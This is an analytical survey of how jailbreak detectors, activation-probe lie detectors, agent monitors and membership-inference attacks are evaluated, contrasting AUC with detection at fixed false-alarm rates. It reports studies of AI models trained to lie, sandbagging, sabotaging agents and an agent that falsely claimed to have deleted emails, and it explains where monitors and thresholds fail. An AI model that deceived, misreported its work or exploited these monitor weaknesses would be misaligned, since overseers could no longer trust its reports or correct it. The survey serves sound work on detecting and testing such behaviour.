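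### Poor ranking and good ranking below the threshold

MTK, HiddenDetect and the activation probe all miss nearly every SAA prompt on Llama-3, but for different reasons. HiddenDetect, with an AUC of 0.090, usually scores a harmless prompt as more suspicious than an attack. The probe's AUC of 0.586 is close to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues call these ranking failures. Lowering the threshold would add false alarms at least as fast as detections over much of the ROC curve, so the operator needs different scores.

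MTK fails on SAA at its operating threshold despite an AUC of 0.918. It scores the attacks above most harmless prompts but below the few that set the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch the attacks but push the false-alarm rate over the limit. Some image detectors, by contrast, had default thresholds that were set too high and could be lowered while keeping false alarms well within the limit.

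Operating-point failures were common. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of 0.85 or higher and a detection rate below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces this to nine combinations, eight of which involve Zulu.

The activation probe also shows why good results on reference data are weak evidence. It had a high AUC on the reference prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues held out from training, but it missed many of the attacks from families that were not in its training data.

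### Changing the reference prompts

Unlike the calibration set, which moves the threshold, the reference prompts change the scores. To test this effect on MTK, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts that resembled SAA but were not from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same references with ordinary malicious prompts. They retrained the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold each time. The table shows detection rates at the 5% setting, averaged over three sets of references.

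| Model | SAA, original | SAA, ordinary replacements | SAA, SAA-like replacements | Other 11 families, original | Other 11, ordinary replacements | Other 11, SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

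On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like references raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100%, but detection of the other attack families was six to seven percentage points lower than with the control. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no lower than with ordinary replacements. On Mistral, the SAA-like references slightly lowered SAA detection and nearly eliminated detection of all other attacks.

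The rank formula helps explain the gains. With the original references on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, an SAA prompt has fewer malicious references ahead of its nearest harmless ones than a harmless prompt does. Its ranks are low, so the isolation forest scores them as close to normal. If 200 malicious references that resemble the attack all come before the ten nearest harmless ones, r rises from 5.5 to 205.5, which is very unusual for a harmless prompt.

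On Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100% when the references were randomly redrawn and the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings stayed fixed. Average AUC varied relatively little across runs of the released system, in which the test prompts also changed. Those runs also suggest that the main results overstate MTK's performance, because the configuration its developers supplied had the highest mean AUC among about 50 configurations on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. But variation between sets of references did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the references are not always the main source of instability.

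The AUC can also change without any useful change in detection. Llama-2's malicious references included three formatting errors that often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, the AUC on SAA rose with the number of these errors (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUC, but the errors contributed little to the low detection rate at the 5% setting.

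### Limits of the study

As in Liu's tests, the attacks are published texts that nobody adapted to the detector, so the detection rates are probably too high. The tests also count a jailbreak prompt as an attack whether or not it would have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automated benchmark had labelled harmful and found that only three gave usable help, so they do not treat the detection rate as the share of harm prevented.

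Three of the families have only 19, 37 and 44 prompts, yet each counts as much in the averages as a family of 500. The four chat models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the study does not establish how the detectors would behave on current, larger models.

The real users' prompts also only approximate another operator's traffic. Lin and colleagues gathered ToxicChat over two weeks in 2023 and kept only the first message of each conversation, and more than 99% of the messages are in English. An automated process chose which WildChat prompts counted as harmless. A company whose users write in other languages or hold long conversations would have to calibrate on its own prompts and measure the false-alarm rate again.

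## Activation probes as lie detectors and agent alarms

One of the jailbreak detectors above was an activation probe that read the user's prompt. Researchers also train probes to catch a model lying, or to predict that an agent is about to follow an attacker's instructions. These probes often have AUCs above 0.9. At a strict threshold, some catch most bad items, but others with similar AUCs catch few or none. In some studies, the AUC and the detection rate don't count the same things.

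### From activations to one score per response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe takes the list x for one token at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · x + b.

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b using activations from text they have labelled honest or deceptive. Logistic regression finds the values that best separate the two groups, with high s for deceptive text and low s for honest text. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Neither method changes the language model.

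*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) rebuilds a well-known probe from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The training data are short factual statements with the last five words removed, which the model processes after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The probe learns from the last five tokens that remain.

The probe scores every token, but an alarm needs one score per response. Apollo's method takes the mean of the reply's token scores. Other researchers take the maximum, or use only the final token. The choice matters when a lie is short. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, five of them state a falsehood and score 4, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 4. The maximum preserves the signal, but a long harmless reply has more chances to contain one high-scoring token, so the alarm threshold has to be higher.

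### Apollo's probe and a threshold set on ordinary chat

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included role play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, according to Cooney and colleagues.

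Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in Apollo's released code. The code pools tokens from all the chat replies and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of *tokens* exceed. But the detector flags a reply by its mean score, so the threshold should be the mean score that 1% of *replies* exceed. With that correction, detection fell to 73.2%.

Differences in reply length may explain why the threshold based on single tokens is the less strict one. It would normally be stricter, because means usually vary less than the scores that go into them. Suppose that 980 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, another 20 have two tokens each, and the short ones score highest. The short replies contribute only 40 of about 196,000 tokens, so the token threshold can lie below all their scores and flag at least 2% of replies.

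A detection rate of 73% at a 1% false-alarm rate is still a good result. Under the equal-spread model, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, well within Apollo's range.

With its threshold set on chat, the probe would rarely flag ordinary conversation, provided that the operator's users resemble those in the calibration set. But the false-alarm rate on chat doesn't show how often the probe flags honest replies in the situations where models lie, such as when the model plays a character or answers under pressure. Apollo's AUCs compare deceptive replies with honest ones from the same tests, whereas the 1% false-alarm rate refers to chat. A probe that reacts to role play rather than to deception could raise few false alarms on chat and many on honest role play.

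When a company monitors all its traffic, most of it is ordinary chat, so a threshold set on ordinary chat is a reasonable start. An auditor who questions a model about its hidden goals needs the false-alarm rate measured on honest answers to similar questions.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors in such an audit. They trained 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a behaviour to study. Some assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others do badly on mathematics questions in English but deny it. The researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning contradicted, then asked each model about its hidden behaviour and, as a control, about behaviours it did not have.

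The paper compares three trained detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The first is Apollo's probe. The second, the paper's own Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations at its yes or no when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third is a logistic regression on the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

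The next table gives their results for lies told under system-prompt instructions and lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest items left unflagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.50. The balanced accuracies are medians.

| Detector | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
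|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. On trained lies, this difference is 30 percentage points for Did-You-Lie but only 4 for Apollo's probe, although their AUCs are equal.

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to that of random flagging, but an AUC of 0.75 is well above chance. A detector can have both if its threshold is very strict. In the equal-spread model, a detector with this AUC catches about 9% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would raise balanced accuracy to 0.68 but cause many more false alarms. A threshold low enough to flag nearly everything would also produce a balanced accuracy near 0.5, so an auditor cannot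 tell from balanced accuracy alone whether to raise or lower the threshold.

A fourth detector, a language-model judge that reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly due to their keeping only lies that someone reading the reasoning could recognise. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors.

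### Lie types that the detector has not seen

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test whether lie detectors work across different kinds of lie. It contains replies from several open models, with each reply labelled as honest or a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of its settings. In one, the model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful intention. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of how it has consistently described itself.

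Cooney and colleagues report that both Apollo-style probes and the method of unrelated questions had balanced accuracies near chance in many Liars' Bench settings. As with the trained lies above, this could result from a strict threshold or a poor ranking. They also question some of the benchmark's labels, having found errors in the harm-pressure data. In their survey of models trained to lie, including some from Liars' Bench, they saw limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has only learned to give a false answer, there may be no lie for a probe to detect.

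*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic study from August 2026 by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about generalisation. Instead of using probes, they fine-tuned the Gemma 3 models themselves to answer whether a transcript contains a lie. Their data came from 12 settings, including flattery, sandbagging at chess, and false explanations of how the model had chosen an answer. They trained each detector on half the lie types and tested it on all of them.

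On the types of lie in the training data, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same model with a suitable prompt and no training. A detector trained on false denials of one ability did well on false denials of another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99.

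The study reports only AUCs. Hopkins and colleagues chose the measure because accuracy depends on the threshold, and a badly placed threshold could hide a good ranking. That makes sense for testing whether a detector has learned anything general, but AUC doesn't determine how many lies the detector catches at a given false-alarm rate. If the ROC curve is concave, an AUC of 0.75 is compatible with detection rates from 2% to 51% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that false-alarm rate, the equal-spread model gives about 9% detection for an AUC of 0.75 and about 50% for the AUC of 0.95 on familiar lies.

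### When some honest examples are really lies

Uncertain labels hurt detection at a low fixed false-alarm rate more than they hurt the AUC. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies by simple signs, such as an answer that changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with more information, about a quarter of them changed, and the researchers write that they still find even their best labels hard to trust.

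A perfect detector, which scores every lie above every honest reply, can appear to miss about half the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate if 2% of the replies labelled honest are actually lies. The mislabelled lies score as high as the other lies, so the measured AUC is 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99. To keep measured false alarms at 1%, the threshold must be above half of the mislabelled lies, which puts it above about half of the correctly labelled lies too. If 5% of the honest labels are wrong, the AUC is still 0.975, but measured detection drops to 20%.

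A low detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate on data like these may therefore be due as much to wrong labels as to a weak detector. Researchers should read the highest-scoring "honest" replies before concluding that the probe is at fault.

### Probes that watch agents

An agent's false report can be easier to label, because the record of its tool use shows what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, broken files or query limits. One agent used up its quota without deleting anything, then reported deleting every email in question. A language model compared the reports with the records and marked the false claims.

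Zhang and colleagues then fed the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. They tested the false-claim probe on 37 Gemini runs that contained a false claim and 295 that didn't. The combined probe raises an alarm if any one of the probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording does.

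| Probe | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms per turn | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Of the 37 runs with false claims, 7 score above the strictest threshold, 21 above the middle one and all 37 above the lowest. Detection rises sharply within a narrow range of thresholds, as it did for the SAA jailbreaks.

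But the detection rates are per run, while the false-alarm rates are per turn, meaning each separate step at which the agent writes something. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. At a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, between 1% and 16% of harmless runs of that length could contain a false alarm, and about 15% would if turns were independent. At 5% per turn, the figure for independent turns is 56%, so the 100% detection rate may come with false alarms in about half of harmless runs.

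The mismatch makes the low result at 1% look worse. For this AUC, the equal-spread model would give 71% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, and the threshold in use is probably looser than that, which would raise the expected detection rate. Catching seven of 37 (19%) is far below 71%, even allowing for the small number of runs.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result at the same nominal false-alarm ceiling of 1%. It tests probes for falsehood on agents that sabotage their tasks, and counts how many steps each monitor flags after the sabotage begins. The best probe for each agent flagged more of these steps than a language-model judge built on Kimi K3, and more than the agent's own model did when asked to monitor or report itself. The largest lead over the Kimi judge was 25 to 28 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. Performance was still improving at about 153,000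 training examples, the most the researchers used, but every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

The October 2026 audit by Gao examines what it takes to turn a good probe into an alarm. It covers four settings:

- *Models Under Pressure*, where the monitor has to recognise high-stakes requests;
- LASR, where it predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request;
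- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out;
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts whether an agent will fail at a task in a web application.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads activations with one that uses only the text and other visible information, and with a combination of the two. Gao used harmless calibration cases to set fixed thresholds for false-alarm ceilings of 5% and 10%. A threshold counted as certified only if there was 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on new cases of the same kind would stay within the ceiling. Certified thresholds are therefore stricter than plain quantiles. On the 100 harmless AgentDojo cases, the certified 5% threshold allows one false alarm, where a plain one would allow five.

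The table shows the main results. The false-alarm rates are those that Gao measured on the test set.

| Setting and monitor | AUC | Calibration cases | False alarms, 5% setting | Detection, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detection, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
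| AgentDojo, activations at final token | 0.803 (groups of runs) | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 (single runs) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Web tasks, activations at final token | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Gao separates three questions that a result like 64% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate combines. Tail identifiability is whether there is enough calibration data to identify a threshold at all. Tail separability is whether bad items score above the highest-scoring good ones, so that a valid threshold catches some of them. Transport is whether a threshold from the calibration set produces the intended false-alarm rate on other data.

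### Can the data identify a threshold?

The web-task monitor has a respectable AUC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 harmless calibration cases. This method needs at least 29 to certify a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 10%, and 59 to keep it below 5%. With no certified threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate was zero. Gao reports this as an abstention because "0% false alarms" in a table would look like a success.

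Scarce calibration data also lowers detection when a threshold does exist. For the high-stakes requests, the certified 5% threshold is the highest score among the 69 calibration cases, and it produced only 0.7% false alarms on the test set. The 64% detection rate therefore applies to a false-alarm rate well below 5%. The equal-spread model would give about 48% detection at 0.7% false alarms and about 78% at exactly 5%. With more calibration cases, the operator could probably set a lower threshold within the 5% limit and catch more.

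### Does the tail separate?

More data would help less with refusals, where Gao had 372 calibration cases. With activations alone, the certified 5% threshold caught 71.9% of refusals, and an ordinary threshold without the safety margin caught 74.8%. The main limit on detection is the overlap between refused and accepted requests near the top of the ranking.

Gao required 80% detection at both ceilings, and neither of the first two monitors met that requirement. As Gao says, the requirement was a choice, and 72% detection may be enough for a monitor that only sends requests to a second check.

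Activations helped in both settings. Adding them to the text monitor for high-stakes requests raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but raised detection at a 5% false-alarm rate from 38% to 64%. For refusals, detection rose from 61% to 72%. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the full text lacks. They can, however, make that information much easier for a small classifier to use.

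Separation is poor on AgentDojo. At the 5% setting, the final-token monitor, which Gao had chosen as the main one, and the text monitor each caught two of 38 positive cases. Together they caught one.

### Single runs and groups of ten

In the audit, the mean-activation monitor had an AUC of 0.922 on AgentDojo but detected none of the 38 positive cases. The two figures come from different rankings. Gao ran the agent ten times on each combination of a user's task and a planted instruction, with some randomness in the agent's choices. The AUC compares single runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker with single runs in which it didn't, while each of the 38 cases is a group of up to ten runs in which it obeyed at least once.

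For the alarm, each group gets the highest score among its harmless runs and, separately, the highest among its harmful runs. A group with both kinds of run counts once as harmless and once as harmful. The threshold depends on the harmless maxima, and the monitor detects a group if any of its harmful runs scores above that threshold.

The maximum over ten harmless runs is usually higher than a single score, so grouping raises the threshold, just as having several steps per task did earlier. Grouping also changes the weighting. When each run counts equally, a few easy cases repeated many times can produce a high AUC. Suppose the agent obeys the attacker in all ten runs of two groups and in one run of each of eight others, which makes 28 harmful runs. If a monitor scores the 20 runs from the first two groups above every harmless run and ranks the other eight at random, its AUC over runs is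 (20 + 8 × 0.5)/28 = 0.86. If each of the ten groups counts equally, its AUC is (2 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.60.

Gao gives no AUC over groups for the mean-activation monitor, but gives 0.803 for the final-token monitor. That figure is a fairer comparison for the final-token monitor's detection rate, which was two groups out of 38, or 5%. Under the equal-spread model, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to 13% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the result is low but compatible with the AUC.

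The zero detection rate is also uncertain, since with 38 groups the true rate could be as high as about 9%. At the 10% setting, the mean-activation monitor raised no false alarms on the 75 harmless test groups, so its threshold may have been too high for those tasks. A lower threshold might have caught more, but nobody could have known that from the calibration set.

Whether ten runs make a sensible group depends on the deployment. Gao describes the choice as a stress test for systems that may retry a task. When Gao recalculated with only the first run of each group, the text monitor caught five of 14 positives (36%) at the 5% setting, and the combined monitor caught two (14%). These rates are far higher than the 5% and 3% for groups of ten. But they come from a different and smaller set of cases, and Gao calculated them afterwards, so they are no better as an estimate of the monitors' quality.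 A company whose agent tries each task once would have to calibrate and test its monitor on single runs.

### Does the threshold transfer?

The AgentDojo thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm ceiling did not keep the monitors below it on the test data. The final-token monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test groups (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test groups had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms from the final-token monitor would have been about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

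The two sets had the same agent, benchmark and type of attack but different user tasks, and that difference was evidently enough to push the false-alarm rate over its target. The text monitor overshot too, so the problem is not limited to activations. An operator might have expected trouble with Dolly and ToxicChat, which differed far more than these two sets, but here the calibration data looked right.

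The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. At that setting, the text monitor and the final-token monitor both caught attacks in Slack but none in the other applications.

### How far Gao's results reach

Gao decided in advance that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 positive groups, but it produced 38. Gao did not add cases to reach the minimum, and the audit labels the result as having insufficient support. Gao fixed the thresholds, layer and averaging method before the test and ran it once, so the bad numbers probably didn't come from picking a bad configuration. The analyses of high-stakes requests and refusals are weaker in this respect, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

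Both agent tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with activations from one layer. AgentDojo covered one type of attack in four simulated workplaces, and the web tasks came from one application. Neither test used attacks adapted to the monitors.

None of the four activation monitors in the audit passed all of Gao's checks for a valid alarm, but Gao warns that four settings chosen for an audit cannot show how often such monitors fail in general. In a separate exploratory test, one change to the training objective lowered the AUC but raised detection at the 10% setting.

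## Membership inference and the dispute over which number to report

Privacy researchers working on membership inference have argued since at least 2021 about whether to report AUC or detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. A membership inference attack takes a trained model and a record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and predicts whether the record was in the model's training data. The attack is a detector whose "bad items" are the members, which are the records in the training data. A false alarm is a non-member that the attack classifies as a member.

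A correct guess about membership can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership inference to extract training data, by getting the model to produce many passages and keeping those that look memorised. Such an attacker loses little by missing members, but false alarms fill the collection with text that was never in the training data.

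### Two attacks with the same AUC

Most papers on membership inference attacks used to report AUC, or accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that both are averages, but privacy fails if an attacker can be sure about even a few people.

Their example compares two attacks. The first is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. On an even mix of members and non-members, both have the same accuracy, since the first scores 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. But the first exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is practically useless.

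The two attacks can also have the same AUC. Suppose the first scores 0.1% of members above every non-member and ranks everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues give about 51%, which seems to be a slip.) Suppose the second outputs only yes or no, and flags 50.05% of members and 49.95% of non-members. Its detection curve is two straight lines that meet at that point, and the area under it is (1 + 0.5005 − 0.4995)/2, which is also 0.5005.

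If false alarms are capped at 0.001% and both attacks are run on a million members and a million non-members, each may flag at most ten non-members. The first attack finds about 1,010 members, and 99% of its flags are correct. The second can only act on a random sample of its flags, and finds about ten members. The first attack is therefore a serious breach even though its AUC looks like chance, whereas the earlier cases combined a high AUC with a poor detection rate.

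### Comparing each record with itself

The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the right answer for a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that a record is a member of that data. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack was right about 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member.

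The loss attack is therefore good at identifying non-members but bad at identifying members. At false-alarm rates below 20%, it does no better than chance. The AUC counts both abilities equally, as it did for the two hypothetical detectors with an AUC of 0.80.

A single threshold on the loss works badly because some images are easy for any decent model and others are hard even for a model that has trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), allows for this by comparing each record with itself. The attacker trains many "shadow models", which imitate the target, so that half of them have seen the record and half have not. The attacker then takes each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to

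φ = log(p / (1 − p)),

which makes the values roughly normal. The next step is to fit one normal distribution to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not. The record's score is the likelihood ratio

Λ = (density of the target's φ among models that saw the record) / (density among models that did not).

This is the Neyman-Pearson score described earlier, estimated separately for each record. Fitting a distribution also lets the attack work at very low false-alarm rates. A method that only counts how many of N shadow models exceed a value cannot be set to a rate below 1/N, which is 0.4% with the 256 models that Carlini and colleagues used.

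The table compares LiRA with four earlier attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy on an even mix | Detection at 0.1% false alarms | Detection at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Entropy-based score, compared within each class | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loss relative to a reference value for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
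| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

LiRA has the best result in every column, so it ranks first by accuracy too, but the ranking of the other four attacks depends on which number is used. The attack that considers only unusual images has the worst accuracy, because it makes no confident guess about the remaining 90%, but at a 0.1% false-alarm rate it catches more members than the other three. LiRA's lead was much smaller on text. Against a small GPT-2 language model, it caught 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, while two earlier attacks caught 1.0% and 1.1%.

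Carlini and colleagues found the same disagreement between the AUC and detection at low false-alarm rates. When they changed the quantity LiRA fits its distributions to, the AUC stayed between 68% and 72%, but detection at low false-alarm rates changed by orders of magnitude. In another test, when they trained the shadow models on images from a different source than the target's, detection fell but the AUC rose considerably, which they could not explain.

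### Curves on logarithmic axes

False-alarm rates up to 0.1% take up only a tenth of a millimetre on an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide. Carlini and colleagues therefore draw the detection curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, which give every tenfold step the same width. On a horizontal axis from 0.001% to 100%, the rates below 0.1% take up two of the five steps. They recommend always publishing this curve, with the detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate as a convenient summary.

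Logarithmic axes can mislead because a rise in detection from 0.01% to 0.1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%, although only the second would make much difference to someone running a monitor. Measuring very low false-alarm rates also requires many non-members. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 to test on, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of one false alarm. Carlini and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attacks ten times, but even the combined runs allow only two false alarms at that rate.

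### Later work on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because the attacker has to train so many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test whether it would work. It beat chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.70 when models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. The AUC was highest (0.699) for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest. When a 44-million-parameter model made two passes over half as many texts, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

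Earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that these papers took their non-members from texts published after the model's training data ended, so an attack could succeed by telling new text from old, without detecting membership. Reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate would not have fixed this, because the flaw is in how the test texts were chosen.

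Two attacks with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a low false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares attacks on models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over six kinds of text, a trained classifier has an AUC of 0.878, and an earlier attack called SAMA has 0.816. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier catches 15% to 40% of members, depending on the kind of text, and SAMA catches 3% to 10%. Under the equal-spread model, those AUCs would correspond to about 25% and 15%. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the classifier catches 4% to 18%, while SAMA's scores are too coarse for such a strict threshold.

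Sometimes the AUC is a fair guide to detection at low false-alarm rates. One attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) has an AUC of 0.719 and catches 5.3% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate and 1.3% at 0.1%. From that AUC, the equal-spread model predicts 6.6% and 1.2%.

Researchers still disagree about which number belongs in the main results. *AutoMIA* (2026) reports the AUC there and puts detection at a 5% false-alarm rate in an appendix. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the AUC together with detection at false-alarm rates of 1%, for practical audits, and 0.1%, for cases where false alarms have serious consequences. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack of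 its kind at extremely low false-alarm rates.

### From privacy to alignment

A researcher with a background in differential privacy later urged alignment researchers to adopt Carlini and colleagues' practice of reporting detection at a low false-alarm rate. The researcher was responding to an Anthropic post about classifiers that detect sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The classifiers' AUCs were all between 97% and 99%. The post also enlarged the part of the ROC curves below a 5% false-alarm rate, which the researcher welcomed. But readers could estimate from the graphs how much the classifiers detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, not at 0.1%, so another team with a better classifier would have had trouble showing how much better it was.

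The researcher asked for detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.001%, and for curves on logarithmic axes. A respondent agreed that the field could use better standard measures, and supplied the main graph on logarithmic axes and a table of detection rates at both levels. This took little extra work, since anyone who can draw a detection curve already has the scores needed to calculate these rates.

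Privacy and alignment researchers need low false-alarm rates for different reasons, though. A privacy attack succeeds if it identifies even one member in a thousand with certainty, but a monitor that detects attacks at that rate fails because it misses the other 999. Alignment researchers can use the same false-alarm rates and plot axes, but they need far higher detection rates before a result counts as good.

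### When the AUC is the better number

The case for reporting the AUC is strongest when nobody knows the highest false-alarm rate that users will accept. *Res-MIA* (2026) prefers the AUC for membership inference because the threshold may vary between deployments. A group that releases a detector faces the same uncertainty. If it reports only the detection rate at 1% false alarms, a user who needs 0.1% or can accept 5% may pick the wrong detector. Using the AUC also prevents the group from choosing a false-alarm rate that favours its own method.

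Small test sets are another reason to report the AUC, because it uses all the good items and not just the few that set the threshold. The window-based attack above had an AUC of 0.719 with a reported spread of 0.003. Its detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate was 1.3% with a spread of 0.4 percentage points, almost a third of the value. Hayes and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their results, where detection varied unexpectedly with model size. When an attack detects so few members, small differences between training runs can change the outcome for enough of them to shift the rate a lot.

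The AUC is also a reasonable choice for testing whether a signal exists, as Hopkins and colleagues did for lie detectors. But Carlini and colleagues note that false-alarm rates above 50% account for more than half of the AUC. When the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is unknown, there is good reason to average over the plausible limits, but few operators would consider a limit of 60%.

### The number an operator gets

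Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to defend because it measures how a detector performs in deployment. Choosing by AUC can lead to the worse detector, as with the two versions of Sheltron. Using the same false-alarm ceiling also makes results from different papers comparable. The differential-privacy researcher found published attacks easier to compare once authors had adopted a common ceiling.

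The main objection, from Bradley, is that a single operating point leaves out performance at nearby points. Reporting detection at several false-alarm ceilings, or the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, answers most of this objection, but it does not help a team whose test set has only 100 good items.

### Bringing in the base rate

A precision-recall curve, unlike the two measures so far, takes the base rate into account. It plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it is the average precision. Two detectors that each catch 50% of bad items, one at a 1% false-alarm rate and the other at 0.1%, look almost the same on an ordinary detection curve. But if one item in 1,000 is bad, their precisions are 5% and 33%, and the precision-recall curve shows that difference.

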